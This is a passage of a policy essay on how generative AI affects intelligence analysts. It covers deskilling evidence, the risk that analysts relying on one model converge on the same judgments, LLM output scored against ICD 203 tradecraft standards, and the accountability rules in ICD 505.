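A later trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. These changes were not significant. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was no different from their starting rate after adjustment for the mix of patients. For both groups, the confidence intervals exclude a decline as large as the one in the Lancet study, although the two studies counted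 different growths. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, reassuring.

Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Pfaff worries about people who learn a job with AI from their first day, and none of this evidence shows what happens to them.

For office work, critics mostly cite *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers. It collected 936 examples of using generative AI at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more of it, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Because the survey relies on workers'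 own accounts at one point in time, it can't show that anyone's abilities declined. Some workers may also have thought less about a task because it needed less thought.

The Microsoft survey paper also argues that if machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* reported this argument as a finding. In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense applies it to the national security workforce, citing both the survey and the Lancet study. Although it is still an argument rather than a finding, it fits intelligence analysis well, because an analyst might read routine reports for years before the one that matters arrives.

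### Studies of analysts

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, but at least one recent study did. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested whether 32 analysts, recruited through a laboratory at North Carolina State University, could tell real images from AI-generated ones. They did better after training. This supports Pfaff's call for AI literacy, but only for detecting fakes. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice, so training may not prevent overreliance.

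No published study appears to have measured whether analysts reason worse without AI after months of working with it. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly gave some of their 30 participants an LLM-based tool built for intelligence analysts. They measured what the tool added while people used it, not their skills afterward. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how 236 West Point cadets responded to advice from an algorithm or a human analyst when identifying targets, and notes that evidence on how militaries actually use AI is still limited.

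Robert Dover, an intelligence scholar at the University of Hull, writes in an essay for Centrum Balticum that if agencies adopt AI properly, analysts will need more skill in method and in judging evidence, because their role is shifting toward finding the machine's errors. He doesn't expect AI to save labor in the short to medium term, although that is the main reason agencies give for buying it. Dover is probably right about the skills analysts will need, but agencies that hand reading and drafting to AI will have to find another way to teach those skills.

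### Five analysts and one model

Homogenization, the narrowing of differences between analysts' judgments, could do harm even if every analyst stayed as skilled as before. Suppose five analysts answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only about 16 percent of the time. If all five follow one model that is also wrong 30 percent of the time, so is the majority, which almost doubles the group's error rate even though each analyst is as accurate as before.

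Agreement among analysts also stops being evidence that they are right if they all follow one model. When five independent analysts are unanimous, they are wrong about 1.4 percent of the time, so a policymaker can rely on their judgment. Five analysts who follow one model are always unanimous, but they are wrong 30 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, five analysts who copy the model do better than five who work independently if the model's error rate is below 16 percent. So the harm from similar judgments depends on how accurate the model is and whether adversaries can find the questions it gets wrong. A foreign service that learns how to make a widely used model give wrong answers can mislead everyone who relies on it.

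Pfaff's remedy is to use several models together with human judgment. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this. They put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success, two models from the same company produced identical sentences. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring true diversity.

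Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that those scores lack a proper comparison. The original paper compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that had looked alarming. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be.

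Some of the effect remains. Pairs of answers in the original data passed a high similarity threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which an analyst can easily try.

Neither paper tests how often models get the same questions wrong, because mottos and metaphors have no right answer. Shared errors matter most for intelligence, since two models that agree on a correct judgment do no harm. Pfaff's remedy depends on how often such errors occur.

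Taking the majority answer of several models could help even if they share many of their errors. Suppose five models are each wrong 30 percent of the time, and half of each model's errors fall on hard questions that all five get wrong. If their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 19 percent of the time. Adding models that fail on those same hard questions cannot bring the rate below 15 percent. For those questions, an agency needs someone whose errors have a different origin, which is a reason to have analysts write down their own view before they consult any model.

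### Human analysts converge too

Human analysts are less independent than the example of five analysts assumes. They take similar training, read the same reporting and write in a house style, and the editors and other agencies that review their drafts favor language everyone can accept. The Senate committee that reviewed the 2002 Iraq estimate, which was written without AI, blamed "group think." Curveball's stories also misled analysts at several agencies, as a shared model would.

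This reply makes the comparison fairer, but the worry remains. Human analysts' judgments converge only partly, and some of that convergence happens after they have read the evidence separately. The State Department's intelligence bureau, for example, disagreed with the Iraq estimate's judgment on the nuclear program, and the estimate included its dissent. If the bureau had started with the same model-written summary and list of hypotheses as everyone else, it might have reached the same judgment as they did.

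Analysts already have a rule that reports tracing back to one informant count as one report, however many agencies pass them along. The same rule should apply to five assessments that rely on the same model, but readers can apply it only if the assessments disclose which model the analysts used and what it contributed.

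## Can AI-assisted analysis meet the standards of ICD 203?

A language model can count one source three times in a paragraph that appears to follow every standard in ICD 203. Suppose an analyst asks a model whether a hostile regime is about to test a long-range missile, and the model drafts this key judgment:

> The regime will very likely test a long-range missile within 30 days. Three separate reports describe fueling at its main test site, and we assume it fuels missiles there only before a launch. The activity could instead be routine maintenance, but its scale makes this less likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the reporting is consistent but we have no direct access to the regime's plans.

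The draft looks like good tradecraft because it describes its sources, takes its likelihood term from ODNI's list, states its confidence in a separate sentence, labels an assumption and considers an alternative. But suppose the only evidence in the file is a satellite image of tanker trucks parked at the test site, an allied service's report describing that image, and a newspaper article quoting an official of the same service.

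The draft then fails on sourcing, because all three reports come from one image. The mistake also distorts the likelihood. Suppose the regime tests a missile in one month out of five, and trucks like these are three times as likely to appear in a month with a test as in one without. The image raises the chance of a test from 20 to 43 percent, which is still "unlikely" on ODNI's scale. Counting it as three independent reports raises the chance to 87 percent, or "very likely."

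The draft also mixes evidence with judgment. The image shows parked trucks, and "fueling" is an interpretation, like "evasively" in McMahon's surveillance case. A reader could easily miss this because the same sentence labels a different assumption. The draft's alternative explanation, maintenance, is easy to dismiss. A more worrying explanation is that the regime knows when satellites pass overhead and parked the trucks there to be seen.

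A hurried human could make all these mistakes. But when a colleague writes carefully, reviewers have some reason to think the colleague also read the sources carefully. That inference is weaker for a model, because its prose sounds careful whether or not the evidence supports it.

In 2024, McMahon set out what an AI tool would have to do for analysts to meet the standards on alternatives and on separating facts from judgments. The tool must cite the original documents, mark which words come directly from them, and avoid characterizing facts unless the analyst asks. It must also explain why each alternative was less persuasive. These requirements would expose most of the flaws in the missile draft. A reviewer who followed the citations would find that all three reports rely on the same image, without needing to know how the model works.

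### How real models have scored

John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a graduate of its program, tested Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards with ODNI's support. They scored the models' output on ODNI's rating scale and compared the results with human analysts' work, according to the university's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at considering alternatives, showing relevance and arguing clearly.

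The university's summary gives no scores, model versions or tasks, and doesn't mention whether the human analysts did better. The models must date from 2025 or earlier, since the journal article was published by February 2026. The task also matters, because a chatbot given a question but no source reports can say little about source quality, and might do better with the reports.

Even so, the pattern is plausible. The models are weak in areas where an analyst has to go back to the reports. Their high marks on alternatives are harder to interpret, because a rater can easily see that a paper offers alternatives but may not notice which ones are missing.

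An informal test had a similar result. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) had GPT-4 apply Heuer's hypothesis-scoring method to the question of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. GPT-4 offered three hypotheses: Russia would use the weapons, would fight only a conventional war, or would use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. It then filled in a matrix of evidence and chose the third. Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft. They didn't mention that the last two hypotheses overlap, since a country can fight a conventional war while using its nuclear weapons to bargain. This is a flaw because Heuer's method works by eliminating hypotheses, so it needs ones that exclude each other.

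GPT-4 was more useful as a critic. When Coulthart and colleagues used it to check the Iran section of the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment against ICD 203 and the directive on sourcing, it flagged the passage on cyber threats as vague and noted the lack of a timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. They didn't score any of its output or compare it with human work. Some of the limits they met no longer apply, such as ChatGPT being able to summarize at most two news articles at a time.

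Researchers have since tested parts of the job. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM a memory module to help it connect people and events across large dossiers. NSPDI's *Testing Time*, by researchers at the University of Virginia, found that many of the 13 models it tested struggled to reason about data that change over time.

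The most realistic test comes from cyber threat analysis, a neighboring field. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests LLMs on a working analyst's routine of judging the relevance of 488 articles, searching 55 web pages for details, and drafting a report. No LLM met operational quality, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey contrasts this result with a study in which GPT-4o beat human experts on questions about structured knowledge. It concludes that the design of a test determines its result.

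The survey also praises *CyberThreat-Eval* for using criteria that analysts judge. But according to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o graded the passages on who was behind an attack and what caused it. One setup built on OpenAI's o3-mini often averaged above 4.5 on root causes. Both models are now old, and the high marks show how much scores can depend on the grader.

No published study appears to have scored the leading models of late 2026 on ODNI's scale. Intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing list the problem as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They note that an LLM can give different answers to identical inputs and invent sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did that.

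### Can anyone trust the scores?

ODNI's rating scale is a 26-page guide that the office has apparently never published. Tim van Gelder, a member of the SWARM Project research group, described and criticized it in a 2019 blog post. For eight of the nine tradecraft standards, raters give a score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). For accuracy, they choose among "unclear," "conditioned" and "unconditioned," labels that seem to describe how firmly the author commits to a judgment. A paper can get top scores and still be wrong, because raters can't know when it appears whether its judgments will prove right.

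Another problem is that individual raters agreed poorly with one another, even after training, when van Gelder's group tested the scale on hypothetical cases. Combining the scores of three independent raters made the results reasonably consistent. ODNI also uses three people, but two agree on a rating and the third checks it. Van Gelder concluded that outsiders don't know how reliable the scale is on real intelligence products. The comparison between AI and human analysts therefore depends heavily on how many people rated each paper, which the university's summary also omits.

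Raters may also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that optimism about ICD 203 assumes that high scores correlate with good reasoning. Their study gave this assumption some support, since scores broadly matched the opinions of the group's own experts. But raters in the group's other study reported that the scale encourages box-ticking. For example, grading how well a paper separates facts from assumptions requires working out what the assumptions are, but a tired rater may only check that the paper labels some.

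Box-ticking matters more for AI-written papers, because LLMs are very good at producing the surface features that a tired rater looks for. Since box-ticking mostly raises scores, Gemini's and Copilot's low marks on sourcing and uncertainty are more believable than their high marks on alternatives and argument. Those two high marks may also partly reflect a single strength, since van Gelder notes that the standards overlap. Arguing well for the best explanation already involves weighing the others.

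A total score would hide most of this. Van Gelder didn't know whether ODNI adds up the ratings, but expected managers would be tempted to. The maximum is 24 points if accuracy is left out. A paper with hopeless logic and perfect marks elsewhere would get 21, and one that failed on sourcing, uncertainty and separating facts from judgments would still get 15. Van Gelder prefers minimum requirements, so that good charts can't make up for bad reasoning.

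Scoring an intelligence paper on its effect on decisions, or on its accuracy once the outcome is known, would avoid some of these problems. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds that agencies have used both methods as well as the standards, and that all three have flaws.

AI will also make checking a larger share of the work. Van Gelder observes that a rater who takes the scale seriously must think through the alternatives and assumptions independently, which can take as much effort as writing the paper. If drafting takes minutes and checking still takes hours, agencies will want to automate the checking. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, already describes the review process as having a "heavy amount of human redundancy." Some of that redundancy is surely waste, but the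 rating experiments suggest that several people have to judge a paper separately to produce reliable scores.

The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. That could work well for mechanical checks, such as whether a likelihood term is on ICD 203's list or a citation leads to a real document. It is riskier for judging the quality of an argument, because if one model writes a draft to meet the standards and a similar model grades it, both may overlook the same alternative hypothesis.

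### Who answers for the judgment

McMahon wants ODNI to add a paragraph on generative AI to ICD 203's standard of objectivity. Analysts would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would cover only judgments. Agencies have long used machine learning to sort and retrieve records, often without analysts knowing, so analysts couldn't reliably report every use of AI.

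Few people dispute that an analyst should answer for the paper, but there is disagreement about how much of the AI's contribution the analyst must be able to explain. McMahon also wants AI tools to meet the National Institute of Standards and Technology's explainability standards, which require explanations to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out using LLMs for analytic judgments, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer.

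McMahon's proposed paragraph would only require analysts to defend the judgment from the evidence, which they can do without understanding the model. This requirement is more sensible, and it resembles what agencies ask of an analyst who inherits a colleague's draft. But meeting it wouldn't establish that the judgment was independent, because people can sincerely defend a conclusion they would never have reached on their own. McMahon concedes that it may be hard to separate what the tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. He proposes a standing working group to study the effects on the standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool in a crisis and another works out how it could contribute to an intelligence failure.

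*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what policymakers need to know to decide how far to rely on AI-assisted analysis. The Alan Turing Institute carried out the research for two British intelligence bodies, using interviews, focus groups and a simulated scenario for senior officials. Much like Zegart, decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust AI-derived findings when other kinds of sources confirmed them.

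That second instinct is sound, but it would have misled them in the missile case. The allied report and the newspaper article look like confirmation from people, but both are based on the same image.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for AI-related caveats, plain assessments with technical detail available on request, and short expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions. They also want guidance on how large AI's role must be before an assessment mentions it. That guidance may matter most in the long run, because readers will start to ignore the AI notice if every paper carries the same one. The study also found that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, since analysts might miss patterns in material they had no time to read. American analysts face a similar tension, because ICD 203 requires them to use all available sources.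 The study by Hughes and colleagues ended in January 2024, so officials' attitudes may have changed.

Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that agencies must consider human factors before they design and deploy these tools. With the missile draft, for example, an analyst who can open the source passage with one click will probably check whether "fueling" appears there, but may not if that means searching three databases on deadline, whatever the standards require.

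### What the rules require

Seven months after McMahon's paper, ODNI answered part of his question in a separate directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive makes personnel "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. They must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must audit their AI systems and keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable." Where relevant, they must design AI so that analysts can follow ICD 203.

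For the missile draft, traceability would help far more than the watermark, because an analyst could follow the link from each claim to its source and see the mistake. A policymaker would learn from the watermark only that AI was involved.

The directive has gaps. It does not define "substantially influenced", and most of it, including the notice rule, does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified and uses lawfully. An analyst could therefore develop a line of argument with a free chatbot, using unclassified material, without triggering the duty to tell readers. On analytic bias, the directive only refers to ICD 203, which doesn't mention AI.

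The directive also bases its risk management and impact assessments on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The new memorandum called for government-wide rules on AI in national security systems within 90 days, after which agencies must update their own policies. It also ordered a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits, which is close to the training McMahon wanted. The directive's provisions on accountability and notice don't depend on the old memorandum, so they presumably still apply.

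A narrower standard from December 2024 tells agencies how to cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. This helps when an analyst uses an AI service as a source, but it is less clear what to cite when a model suggested the hypothesis or drafted the argument. The CIA's Michael Ellis says analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. The article includes how to distinguish AI synthesis from human judgment in its list of open questions.

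In May 2026 a contributor to The Cipher Brief proposed extending the sourcing standard to cover the data a model received, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. Pfaff also wants a record of prompts. The contributor thinks ICD 505 was meant to fill this gap but leaves more work to do. He or she would build the standards into the AI tools, and warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise."

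New paperwork could easily make that danger worse. The raters already described box-ticking under the existing standards. An analyst who must justify the choice of model for every paper will soon paste in the same sentence each time, especially if the agency offers only one or two models.

However, the proposed records aren't equally useful. A prompt shows whether the analyst asked a leading question, such as "why is the regime preparing a test?" The same prompt can produce different text, so the tool should save the output as well. The model's name lets readers see when five agreeing assessments relied on one system. Software can record all of this automatically. The agency that bought the model and can test it should explain why it was chosen, and analysts would need to explain only why they departed from the usual choice.

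Even with automatic logs, someone has to read the three reports behind the missile draft and notice that they describe the same trucks.
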